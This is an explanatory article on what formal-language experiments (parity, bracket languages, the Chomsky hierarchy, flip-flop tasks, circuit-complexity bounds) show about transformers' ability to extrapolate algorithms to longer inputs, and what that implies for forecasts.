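# What formal language experiments imply for forecasts of algorithmic generalization in transformers

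## What does it mean for a transformer to learn a formal language?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Researchers train transformers on such languages, usually on short strings, and then test them on longer ones. For most of these languages, a short program gives the right answer for a string of any length, so researchers can tell exactly where a model goes wrong. Nobody can write down a rule like that for good English prose. People use the test results to forecast how well language models will handle long chains of exact steps, as in arithmetic, bookkeeping or tracing a program by hand.

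### Strings, rules and machines

A formal language is a set of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. The set may be infinite. *One model for the learning of language* points out that a run of English adjectives before a noun has the structure of a very simple formal language, "zero or more *a*s".

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by the kinds of rules they allow, a ranking now called the Chomsky hierarchy. Each rank turned out to match a type of machine, and the machines differ in their memory.

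| Level | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | A fixed number of states | Some 0s, then some 1s: 00011 |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | States plus a stack, with only the top entry in reach | Some *a*s, then equally many *b*s: aaabbb |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | States plus a tape no longer than a fixed multiple of the input | A word written twice: abbabb |
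| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | States plus an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

Each level includes everything below it. To check 00011, a machine only has to remember whether a 1 has appeared yet. To check aaabbb it has to remember how many *a*s it saw, and that number can outgrow any fixed set of states. A stack solves the problem: push an entry for each *a*, remove one for each *b*, and accept if the stack runs empty exactly at the end. The doubled word defeats a stack, which hands symbols back in reverse order, so the machine needs a tape that it can move along. At the top level a Turing machine can run the machine that the string describes and accept if it halts. (If it never halts, the answer never comes.)

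Parity, the task of deciding whether a binary string contains an even number of 1s, belongs to the regular level, the lowest of the four. Its automaton has two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches state when it reads a 1, stays put on a 0, and accepts if it finishes in Even. On 1101 it moves from Even to Odd, back to Even, stays there on the 0, and moves to Odd on the last 1, so it correctly rejects the string, which has three 1s. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, define the language as the odd strings instead, which only swaps "accept" and "reject". The automaton needs one bit of memory, however long the string is.

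### The transformer in outline

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which work quite differently from automata. The model splits its input into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It usually adds a positional encoding, which marks the token's position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a score s_j for that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k), which sum to one, and takes the weighted average of transformed vectors from those positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.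 One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the full equations and catalogues the variants that theorists use.

An automaton takes one step per symbol, so it takes more steps on a longer string. A transformer processes all the symbols in parallel and has the same number of layers however long the input is. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that information can therefore make at most L hops in one pass through a network with L layers.

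This design works very well for some tasks, such as deciding whether most bits in a string are 1s. If attention spreads its weight equally over 1101, the average of the bits is 3/4, and anything above 1/2 is a majority. The design works poorly for parity, because flipping one bit in a string of length n always reverses the answer but changes the average by only 1/n.

### Three ways to set the test

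Experimenters use three different tests of whether a transformer has learned one of these languages, and the answer can depend on the test.

The most literal way to learn a formal language is to recognize it, which means reading a string such as 1101 and accepting or rejecting it. Butoi and colleagues argue for this protocol because the Chomsky hierarchy ranks recognizers, so an experiment meant to test it should use recognizers too. The hard part is choosing negative examples, which are strings outside the language. If the language is 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, a random string of forty symbols looks nothing like a member, and a network can reject it with a superficial check. Butoi and colleagues therefore made about half of their negative examples by taking a member of the language and randomly inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols.

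Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, avoided the problem by using transduction, in which the model reads one string and produces another. In a reversal task, for example, 1101 becomes 1011. They scored each model by the share of output symbols it got right. Their ranking is therefore of functions and, as they acknowledge, not strictly of languages, although the machines are the same as those used for languages, with an output added. When Butoi and colleagues ran recognition versions of the same tasks, the network architectures ranked differently on several of them, including reversal and binary addition.

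In the third protocol, the model outputs the automaton's state after every symbol. For 1101, the correct output is Odd, Even, Even, Odd. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) trained models this way on sequences of 64 states. This protocol probably provides the most supervision of the three, since each training string has a label for every symbol, while recognition provides a single bit per string. The experimenter can also see at which symbol a model first gets the state wrong.

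Plain next-token prediction, the way language models learn from text, is a poor substitute for deciding whether a string belongs to the parity language. Both 0 and 1 can follow any prefix of a parity string, so the number of 1s affects only whether the string can end there.

### Why longer strings count as evidence

In any of these protocols, a model can do well without learning the language if the test strings are no longer than the training strings. Butoi and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols. There are about 2.2 trillion binary strings that short, so a model that handles new ones correctly has not just memorized its examples. But it may have learned a procedure that works only at those lengths. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that such procedures exist for every finite automaton. A transformer can reproduce T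 steps of the automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T, and often with a constant number. They also found that standard training leads to these shortcuts, which are brittle.

This is why researchers are interested in length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. The rule "switch on a 1" applies at any length, so a network that has learned it should do as well at 500 symbols as at 40, unlike a network that relies on some regularity of short strings. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on lengths up to 40, tested them on lengths from 41 to 500, and call success in that range "strong evidence" that a network has learned the correct algorithm. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, likewise treat length generalization as the sign that a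 network has learned an algorithm rather than a length-dependent heuristic.

A model's failure to generalize is harder to interpret than its success. Infinitely many rules fit the same short training strings, so a network that extends them in an unwanted way has made no mistake about the data. A model may also fail on long inputs only because their positional encodings take values that were absent from training, as Delétang and colleagues suspected of their transformers.

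Passing a test does not prove that a transformer has learned a language, because every test has a maximum string length. For example, the language of strings with an even number of 1s and at most 500 symbols agrees with parity on every string in a test that ends at 500 symbols, but disagrees on infinitely many longer strings. Strobl and colleagues make the general point that a maximum length makes every language finite, which removes most of the distinctions in the hierarchy.

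Two rules of modest size can agree on every string up to some enormous length and differ on longer ones. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that in general no algorithm can compute a length beyond which such differences cannot first appear, even for two-layer transformers. When every number inside the network has a fixed precision, as on real hardware, they found a bound exponential in the size of the rule and showed that some rules need strings that long. Henry and colleagues similarly showed that if two fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings agree on every string up to a certain finite length, they agree on all strings.

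That guarantee covers only a narrow class of languages. Networks of this type match automata that never return to a state they have left, but the parity automaton switches back and forth between two states. For parity and most of the tasks that interest forecasters, tests on long inputs still provide only inductive evidence of generalization.

### Can, does, and how often

"Transformers can't do parity" is a common summary of this literature. It runs together three claims, and one of them is false.

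Expressivity concerns what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. It also constructs weights for a four-layer transformer that can, using ordinary softmax attention and a positional encoding that does not depend on input length. Earlier constructions needed only two layers but relied on less realistic assumptions.

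Learnability concerns what training on a finite set of examples produces, and the results for parity are poor. The five-layer transformers of Butoi and colleagues averaged 0.56 on parity strings of up to 500 symbols, where guessing gives 0.50. Even when the experimenters selected models using strings of up to 80 symbols, the best of 40 runs reached 0.60. They label this second figure a measure of "expressivity", which can confuse readers because a failed search does not show that no solution exists. However, the four-layer construction uses its own positional encoding, so it does not prove that a solution exists for their exact network either. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) argues more broadly that theories of expressivity do not account for what gradient descent learns in practice. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports the same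 pattern, with small transformers extending counting and majority tasks to longer inputs but not parity.

Reliability describes how often, and over what range, a trained system answers correctly in use. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposed a strict measure called the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model solves every instance under a fixed prompt. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, had a horizon of 4 on parity because it answered correctly for all 30 strings of one to four symbols but wrongly said that 11000 has an odd number of 1s.

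Average accuracy can hide differences of this sort. Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but the smaller model made its first error when a factor reached 34, and the larger when a factor reached 43. However, rewording the prompt moved the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon anywhere between 26 and 43, so a single figure applies to a model with a particular prompt.

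### Three kinds of forecast

The most secure forecasts concern a single forward pass. He and colleagues proved that any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times amounts to a circuit of fixed depth (the class TC0, in the usual formal setting). If no such circuit can solve a task, no training method will make a transformer solve it in one pass once inputs are long enough. In their experiments, the length that models could handle grew with depth. When tracking which of 60 arrangements five objects were in, models with two, four and eight layers kept up for roughly 8, 30 and 110 moves. Circuits of this kind can compute parity, so its difficulty comes from training and supports only a weaker, empirical forecast. Delétang and colleagues made such a forecast when they suggested that more data and larger transformers might not be enough to climb the Chomsky hierarchy. In their main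 experiments, the models did not feed their outputs back in, so the suggestion is best read as a claim about one pass.

Forecasts about a model that writes out its steps need different evidence. A model that writes Odd, Even, Even, Odd while going through 1101 only has to combine the last state with the next bit, which it can easily do in one pass, and it gets another pass for each token it writes. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for parity with such steps and a much less favourable one without them. On the 60-arrangement task, the small models that He and colleagues trained to write the running state were right at every length tested, up to 128 moves, and fell to chance when the experimenters erased what the models had written. But those models were trained on exactly the right steps. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that was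 given the same task in words and reasoned in its own way, got 29% right at eight moves. A forecast therefore depends on whether a model will choose suitable steps and how accurately it will carry out each one.

A forecast about a whole system, including the tools and checks around the model, differs from a forecast about the model alone. One line of code computes the parity of a string of any practical length, and Sato grants that an agent with a calculator may have an infinite zero-error horizon for multiplication. But the agent may still make errors by deciding not to call the tool because the numbers look small, or by mishandling the result.

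A system's error rate also depends on how it combines its parts. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) analyses parity split over many model calls, each of which reports the parity of its share. It shows that the final answer is wrong only if an odd number of calls err. If m independent calls each err with probability ε, the chance of a wrong answer is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^m) / 2. For a hundred calls with a 1% error rate, this is about 43%, although at least one call errs in 63% of runs. Parity is unusual in letting errors cancel. In other tasks, a single error may make the final answer wrong, or a check may catch it, and a forecaster cannot tell which to expect from the error rate of the network alone.

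## Which languages and tasks do trained transformers extrapolate?

Small transformers trained from scratch extrapolate well when the answer depends on comparing counts, or on a few symbols in places that are easy to find. They extrapolate badly when they have to track a changing state, even one with only two possible values. The main experiments behind this pattern date from 2020 to 2024 and used networks with 117 to about 100 million parameters. These experiments are therefore evidence about the architecture and its training, and only indirectly about today's language models.

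### Counters generalize, cycles do not

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained transformers on 27 languages. Every string given to a model belonged to the language, and after each symbol the model predicted which symbols could legally come next. A test string counted as correct only if all the predictions were right. For most languages, the training strings had at most 50 symbols, and the test strings were up to two or three times as long.

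Nine of the 27 were counter languages. To recognize one of these, a finite automaton needs one or more counters that it can raise, lower or reset to zero. The nine included balanced brackets, several kinds of bracket that may interleave, as in ([)], and strings such as aabb and aabbcc. Transformers without positional encodings generalized on all nine, getting between 93% and 100% of the longest test strings entirely right. (A standard absolute encoding spoiled seven of the nine results. On strings like aabbcc, accuracy at the longest lengths fell from 100% to 5.3%.)

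A transformer has no counter, but it can check whether brackets balance by taking an average. If each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1, and attention weights all symbols equally, the average is the current nesting depth divided by the length. After (()( it is 2/4. The average is positive while some bracket is open, zero when everything balances, and negative if a closing bracket has come too early. Only the sign matters, so the rule works at any length until the fractions become too small for the network's numerical precision. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a similar construction handles interleaved brackets. They also found a mechanism very close to this one in trained models, where attention was nearly uniform and its output had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratio of depth to length.

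Resets are harder because when a special symbol sets the counter back to zero, a single layer without positional encodings cannot determine how much of the input came before that symbol. On brackets with resets, one-layer models got 38.9% of the longer strings right, while two-layer models got 99.2%.

The other 18 languages were regular, so their automata need no counter. Transformers generalized on only six of them. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, scored 100% on all 18.

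The six successes were all star-free languages. A language is star-free if one can define it using unions, intersections, complements and concatenations, without an operator for unlimited repetition. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because one can define them as the strings that start with *a*, end with *b* and never have the same letter twice in a row. The language of even-length strings of *a*s is not star-free, because it requires counting modulo 2. The transformers failed on all seven languages that were not star-free. On parity, they got 68.7% of strings right at training lengths and none at longer ones. On even-length strings of *a*s, they got 100% right at training lengths and again none at longer ones.

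The transformers also failed on five star-free languages, so being star-free was not enough for generalization. One was the language of balanced brackets nested at most two deep, where accuracy fell from 74.6% at the lengths seen in training to 3.1% at longer ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues hypothesized that transformers generalize only on star-free languages of "dot-depth" one, whose definitions need very little nesting of one concatenation inside another. This fit their results, but they did not establish it theoretically.

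### Fifteen tasks from three levels of the hierarchy

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, comparing the transformer with four recurrent networks. The plain recurrent network (RNN) updates a vector of numbers after each symbol, much as an automaton updates its state, and the LSTM adds a memory cell. The Stack-RNN and Tape-RNN also learn to operate an external stack or tape.

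All the networks trained for a million steps on random strings of up to 40 symbols, with new strings drawn throughout. The score is the percentage of output symbols that a network got right, averaged over test lengths from 41 to 500, and a score of at least 90% counts as solving the task. Each transformer score is the best of 150 runs, which covered every combination of ten random seeds, three learning rates and five options for positional encoding, including none.

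| Level | Task | Transformer | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Even pairs (do the first and last symbols match?) | 96.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Regular | Simple modular arithmetic (1 + 2 − 4, modulo 5) | 24.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20 |
| Regular | Parity | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Regular | Cycle navigation (position after moves around a ring of five) | 61.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20 |
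| Context-free | Stack manipulation | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Context-free | Reverse string | 62.3 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Context-free | Modular arithmetic with brackets | 32.5 | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 20 |
| Context-free | Solve equation (find the unknown, modulo 5) | 25.7 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 20 |
| Context-sensitive | Duplicate string | 52.8 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 50 |
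| Context-sensitive | Missing duplicate (restore a hidden symbol in a doubled string) | 56.4 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 55.2 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Context-sensitive | Odds first (symbols in odd positions, then the rest) | 52.8 | 51.0 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Context-sensitive | Binary addition | 54.3 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Context-sensitive | Binary multiplication | 52.2 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 50 |
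| Context-sensitive | Square root | 52.4 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 50 |
| Context-sensitive | Bucket sort (put digits from 0 to 4 in order) | 91.9 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 20 |

Three of the recurrent networks match the Chomsky hierarchy fairly well. The RNN solves only the four regular tasks, the Stack-RNN adds three of the four context-free tasks, and the Tape-RNN adds four context-sensitive ones. One of the Tape-RNN's built-in actions jumps by exactly the length of the input, which makes copying much easier.

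The transformer solves two tasks, even pairs at the bottom of the hierarchy and bucket sort near the top. It fails the other three regular tasks, and does barely better than guessing on parity and simple modular arithmetic. Networks of up to 25 layers generally did no better, which is why the experimenters have doubts about scaling.

Success on even pairs and bucket sort depends little on memory. The answer to even pairs depends on two symbols, and attention can access both directly. The output of bucket sort depends only on how many times each symbol appears in the input.

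Cycle navigation also depends only on counts, but the counts must be exact. Delétang and colleagues found that the first layer of a transformer trained on this task computed the share of each type of move in the input. As with parity, a single symbol changes these shares less as the string grows. The internal representations of the five possible answers formed separate clusters for short strings, but the clusters gradually merged as the strings got longer. This explains why the model could do much better than guessing without solving the task.

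The bucket sort result is weaker than it looks, because a network can pass without sorting any long string correctly. A sorted string consists of at most five blocks of equal digits, so a network that gets the counts roughly right will get most positions right. With 250 digits, it could misplace all four boundaries by five positions and still score 92%. Bhattamishra and colleagues would have given the same outputs a score of zero.

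Taking the best run also overstates how well the transformer usually does. Averaged over random seeds, it scored 67.7 on even pairs and 35.7 on bucket sort, so a typical training run solved neither. The average is more useful for forecasting what a single training run will produce, while the best run is the right figure for asking whether this training procedure can ever find a solution.

### The answer in one pass

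The transformer in the table was an encoder, which takes in the whole input at once. The input included a blank for each symbol of the answer, and the network filled in all the blanks in a single pass. On a task such as string duplication, a language model would instead generate the answer one token at a time.

Delétang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a transformer that generates its answer one symbol at a time and takes its previous output as input. Its score on duplicating a string rose from 52.8 to 100.0. They suggest this is because the next symbol to copy always lies the same distance back within a given string. On bucket sort, however, the score fell from 91.9 to 40.4, which they attribute to the new model being able to attend only to earlier symbols. Each version therefore solves only one context-sensitive task, bucket sort for the original and string duplication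 for the new one. The score on binary addition improved from 54.3 to 69.0, still far from a solution, and the score on reversing a string fell slightly.

About half of the tasks, including parity, have a single-symbol answer, so feeding it back makes no difference. Neither version wrote intermediate results, so these scores don't apply to models that write out their steps.

### Why the hierarchy sorts transformers badly

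Bhattamishra and colleagues found an even sharper mismatch than the one in the table. Transformers extrapolated perfectly to three times the training length on strings like aabbcc, which form a context-sensitive language. But they got none of the longer strings right on even-length strings of *a*s, which a two-state automaton can recognize. They also handled brackets nested to any depth well, which form a context-free language, but failed when the depth was limited to two, which makes the language regular.

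Counterintuitively, the depth limit in the last example makes the task harder. With no limit, another opening bracket is always legal, so the model only has to detect whether any bracket is open. With a limit of two, it also has to determine whether the depth is exactly two. An average over the whole string makes it easy to detect an open bracket but hard to determine the exact depth.

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by how much memory they require, but this doesn't measure a transformer's main difficulties. A transformer has few layers in which to perform sequential steps, and attention makes exact counts imprecise. Remembering earlier input is less of a difficulty because the entire input is available at every layer.

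Recurrent networks fit the hierarchy better because they work more like the machines that define it. Delétang and colleagues found that the internal states of an RNN trained on parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running answer and the last symbol read. These clusters form an automaton with twice as many states as parity requires. On string reversal, the Stack-RNN pushed every symbol until the input ended, then popped them all. In the transformer, they found that attention was averaging.

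Even recurrent networks fit the Chomsky hierarchy only loosely. The LSTM solves bucket sort, probably because its memory cell can act as a set of counters. A recurrent network with a more elaborate stack solved the context-sensitive missing-duplicate task, even with the stack cut to a single cell. Delétang and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks and training procedure they tried.

Researchers have since looked for a ranking that suits transformers. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), for example, sorts regular languages by whether C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, can express them.

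### Rare errors in remembering one bit

In the experiments so far, when transformers fail, they mostly fail on a large share of inputs. The flip-flop task, which requires a model to remember only one bit, produces a different kind of failure. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used strings of instructions, each followed by a bit. Here w means write, i means ignore and r means read. After an r, the model has to repeat the bit that followed the most recent w, so the string w 0 i 1 i 0 r must continue with 0.

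A two-layer transformer can represent this task exactly, and attention seems ideal for it, because the model only has to find the last w and copy the bit next to it. In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", 10% were writes and 10% were reads. Every string had 512 symbols in both training and testing, so the tests measured generalization to different instruction frequencies rather than to longer strings. In the "sparse" test, 98% of instructions were "ignore", so a write came about once in a hundred instructions instead of once in ten. In the "dense" test, only 10% were "ignore", so writes and reads came in rapid succession.

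On strings like those in training, nearly all the models made no errors in 26,508 reads. On the sparse and dense strings, with about 350,000 reads in each test, they made occasional errors with no obvious pattern, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The number of errors varied greatly between training runs that differed only in random seed, and even between successive checkpoints of one run. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it had 133,000 parameters, compared with 19 million for the study's standard transformer, and was trained on a twentieth as much data.

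"Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling" reports results from 10,625 transformers trained to try to eliminate the glitches. Making the network larger had no consistent effect. Heavy dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the input representation during training, cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Penalizing diffuse attention also helped a great deal, although some of the resulting models attended very sharply to the wrong write. Including sparse and dense strings in the training data worked best by far. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs had no detectable errors, and a model trained on the rare cases is no longer extrapolating to them.

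One of the languages in the 2020 experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues was equivalent to a flip-flop. It consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so 0 and 1 act as writes and 2 means ignore. The transformers got every string of up to 50 symbols right, and 68.7% of those with 51 to 100.

For forecasts of long procedures, glitches are in some ways worse news than the parity result because they are harder to detect. Testing a model on longer parity strings reveals the failure at once, but a model that glitches could easily make no errors on a few thousand typical flip-flop strings. Liu and colleagues suspect that glitches inside large language models cause some of their reasoning errors, but they did not test this and say that doing so would be difficult.

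### How the protocol changes the verdict

Butoi and colleagues turned many of the tasks in the table into recognition problems in FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition), a benchmark of 18 languages. Their transformers, which had about 64,000 parameters, averaged 0.99 on even pairs, 0.98 on strings that begin with 1, and 0.97 on strings with more 1s than 0s. These were the only languages on which the transformers' average beat those of both recurrent networks. On the other 15, the transformers averaged between 0.56 and 0.84. The overall pattern matches the earlier work, but the results for some individual tasks differ.

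Strings of the form 010101 are the clearest case. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers predicted the next legal symbol perfectly at twice the training length. In FLaRe, where transformers had to recognize the language, they averaged 0.72, and the best of 40 runs reached 0.86. FLaRe used longer test strings, up to 500 symbols, and all its transformers used a sinusoidal positional encoding. The tasks also differ a great deal in difficulty, because a model can predict the next symbol from the last one alone, but to recognize the language it has to notice a single misplaced symbol anywhere in the string.

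Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that a perfect next-symbol predictor is also a recognizer, because one can reject a string as soon as it contains a symbol the model did not predict. This is true, but the person or program applying the rule has to check the model's prediction at every position and combine the results. The network in FLaRe has to do all of this inside its own layers.

FLaRe's scores also need careful interpretation, because only about a quarter of the test strings are hard negatives, made by editing members of the language. On 010101, a network that rejected the random strings and accepted everything else would score about 0.75, so an average of 0.72 indicates that the models had learned very little. Butoi and colleagues found that the transformer had the most trouble with strings one or two edits away from the language, even though it had trained on many of them.

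Butoi and colleagues report that transformers do well on even pairs and recurrent networks struggle, the opposite of what Delétang and colleagues found. Most of this disagreement is about averages. In FLaRe, the RNN averaged 0.60 and the LSTM 0.83, but the best run of each network, transformer included, reached 1.00. Delétang and colleagues' best transformer run also passed, with 96.4. In both studies, then, all three networks can learn the task. Which ones do so reliably could depend on details such as the number of layers, the use of dropout and the amount of training data.

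Scoring bucket sort digit by digit gives partial credit for imperfect sorts, and the recognition version of the task removes it. The network sees a string of digits followed by a proposed sorted version and must decide whether that version is exactly right. Transformers averaged 0.63, and their best run reached 0.88. It would be risky to cite the 91.9 in the earlier table as evidence that transformers learn to sort.

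The amount of feedback in training also matters, at least at lengths seen in training. In their earlier work on shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of length 100 and gave them the correct state after every symbol. For each of the 19 automata they tried, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same length. One of the 19 was parity, on which Bhattamishra and colleagues had reached only 68.7% at lengths seen in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that less direct feedback may explain the earlier failures. When they hid most of the state labels for a harder automaton, their transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, while LSTMs were unaffected.

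Researchers still use recognition tasks for newer architectures. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) trains looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, and makes most of its negative examples the same way as FLaRe. But its negative examples for Boolean formulas are well-formed formulas that evaluate to false, so the network cannot succeed just by checking the syntax.

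Transformers have failed to extrapolate parity to longer strings whichever protocol was used. Those that predicted legal symbols got no long string entirely right, and those that gave a single answer or recognized the language scored close to chance. Liu and colleagues' models saw the correct state after every symbol during training, but their accuracy still fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. It also fell on strings of the training length when the share of 1s moved away from one half, which suggests that the models counted the 1s and had learned which of the totals common in training were even.

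## Why is a task that a transformer can represent often not learned?

Some settings of a transformer's weights compute parity correctly for strings of every length, but training does not find them. Other tasks, such as tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, are probably impossible in a single forward pass once the input is long enough, whatever the weights. These failures have different causes, so a theorem about one is little help in predicting the other.

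### What a circuit of fixed depth can compute

Theorists study the forward pass by comparing it to a circuit, which is a loop-free network of gates that each take in some bits and output one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of a single length, so theorists consider families with one circuit for every length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the three classes below, size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

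| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Does the string contain a 1? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | Fixed | Parity |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows with log n | Is a formula such as (0 AND 1) OR (NOT 0) true? |

Each class contains the one above it. It has been known since the 1980s that no AC0 circuit family computes parity. TC0 circuits can compute it because majority gates, given some extra constant inputs, can test whether at least k bits are 1. For each k, the circuit tests whether exactly k bits are 1, and it accepts if the test succeeds for some even k. On 1101, only the test for k = 3 succeeds, so the circuit rejects. The circuit's depth does not grow with the length of the input.

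Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its internal numbers have about log n bits for an input of length n, it can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. The intuition is that a layer only adds, multiplies, divides and takes exponentials, all of which threshold circuits of fixed depth can do, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth fixed. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the result to numbers whose bit count grows as any power of n, so coarse rounding is not the cause of the limit.

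TC0 includes multiplication and division of very long numbers, so this theorem is no reason to expect a transformer to fail at long multiplication in a single pass.

### Shuffling five objects

The standard candidate for a regular-language problem outside TC0 is S5, the task of composing a sequence of reorderings of five objects. Barrington proved in 1986 that S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1, so S5 is in TC0 only if the two classes are equal. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it, and *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) still describes the question as open. The common claim that a transformer cannot solve S5 in one pass therefore depends on a conjecture, and it applies only to inputs that are long enough for the network in question.

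Tracking permutations of four or fewer objects breaks down into a few counters that each cycle through a small number of values, which TC0 circuits can handle. Chiang explains that every regular language is either in a class inside TC0 or as hard as tracking permutations of five objects (S5). Parity, flip-flop and cycle navigation are all in that class, so the circuit bound cannot explain why transformers fail to extrapolate on them.

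### Depth that grows with the logarithm of length

A little extra depth removes the limit for every regular language. The construction of Liu and colleagues combines symbols in pairs instead of following the automaton's state from left to right. Each symbol corresponds to a function from states to states. For parity, 1 means "switch" and 0 means "stay", so 1101 becomes switch, switch, stay, switch. The first pair combines into "stay" and the last pair into "switch". Those two combine into "switch", which takes Even to Odd. Four symbols need two rounds of combining, and a thousand need ten. The same method works for shuffles, because two shuffles in a row equal one shuffle.

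This construction uses different weights for each input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives weights that work at every length, provided the network repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times for an input of n symbols. Without the repetition, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, so 32 layers can handle up to 64 symbols and 80 layers can handle up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding. These figures are guarantees, and better constructions might handle longer inputs at the same depth.

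For S5, then, the circuit bound limits the input length a transformer can handle, and that limit can double with every few added layers. Extra width is a poor substitute for depth, because at fixed depth the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length n to take a transformer outside TC0.

Training can find solutions of roughly this efficiency. In the 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million shuffles of five objects, restricted to the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. They measured n, the number of moves into a sequence for which each network stayed at least 95% accurate. In networks with 6 to 24 layers, the best runs fitted the formula depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so adding about five layers doubled n. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven moves. The constants depend on the setup, since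 the formula gives about 31 moves for eight layers but the eight-layer models of He and colleagues reached about 110. The training sequences were as long as the test sequences in the 2025 experiments, so these results provide no evidence of extrapolation.

### Parity by hand

Two layers are enough for a transformer to compute parity for inputs of any length. Chiang and Cholak (2022) show this in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* by setting the weights by hand. The input has n tokens, including a start marker at position 0, and k of them are 1s.

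1. Attention in the first layer weights all tokens equally, which gives the fraction k/n.
2. The positional encoding at position i contains the fraction i/n. The feed-forward network compares it with k/n and leaves a small mark only where i = k.
3. In the second layer, one attention head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the mark is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

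In the string 1101, the mark is at position 3, so the number of 1s is odd. The network classified strings of up to 1,000 symbols perfectly, but with almost no confidence. When n is even, the absolute value of its final output is less than 2/n², so it gives the right answer a probability of at most 0.505 for n = 10 and 0.5000005 for n = 1,000.

Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a fixed spread, can magnify this difference. In its original form, it can magnify any difference, however small, to full size. Practical versions add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification. With the common value ε = 0.00001, each application can magnify the difference by a factor of at most about 316.

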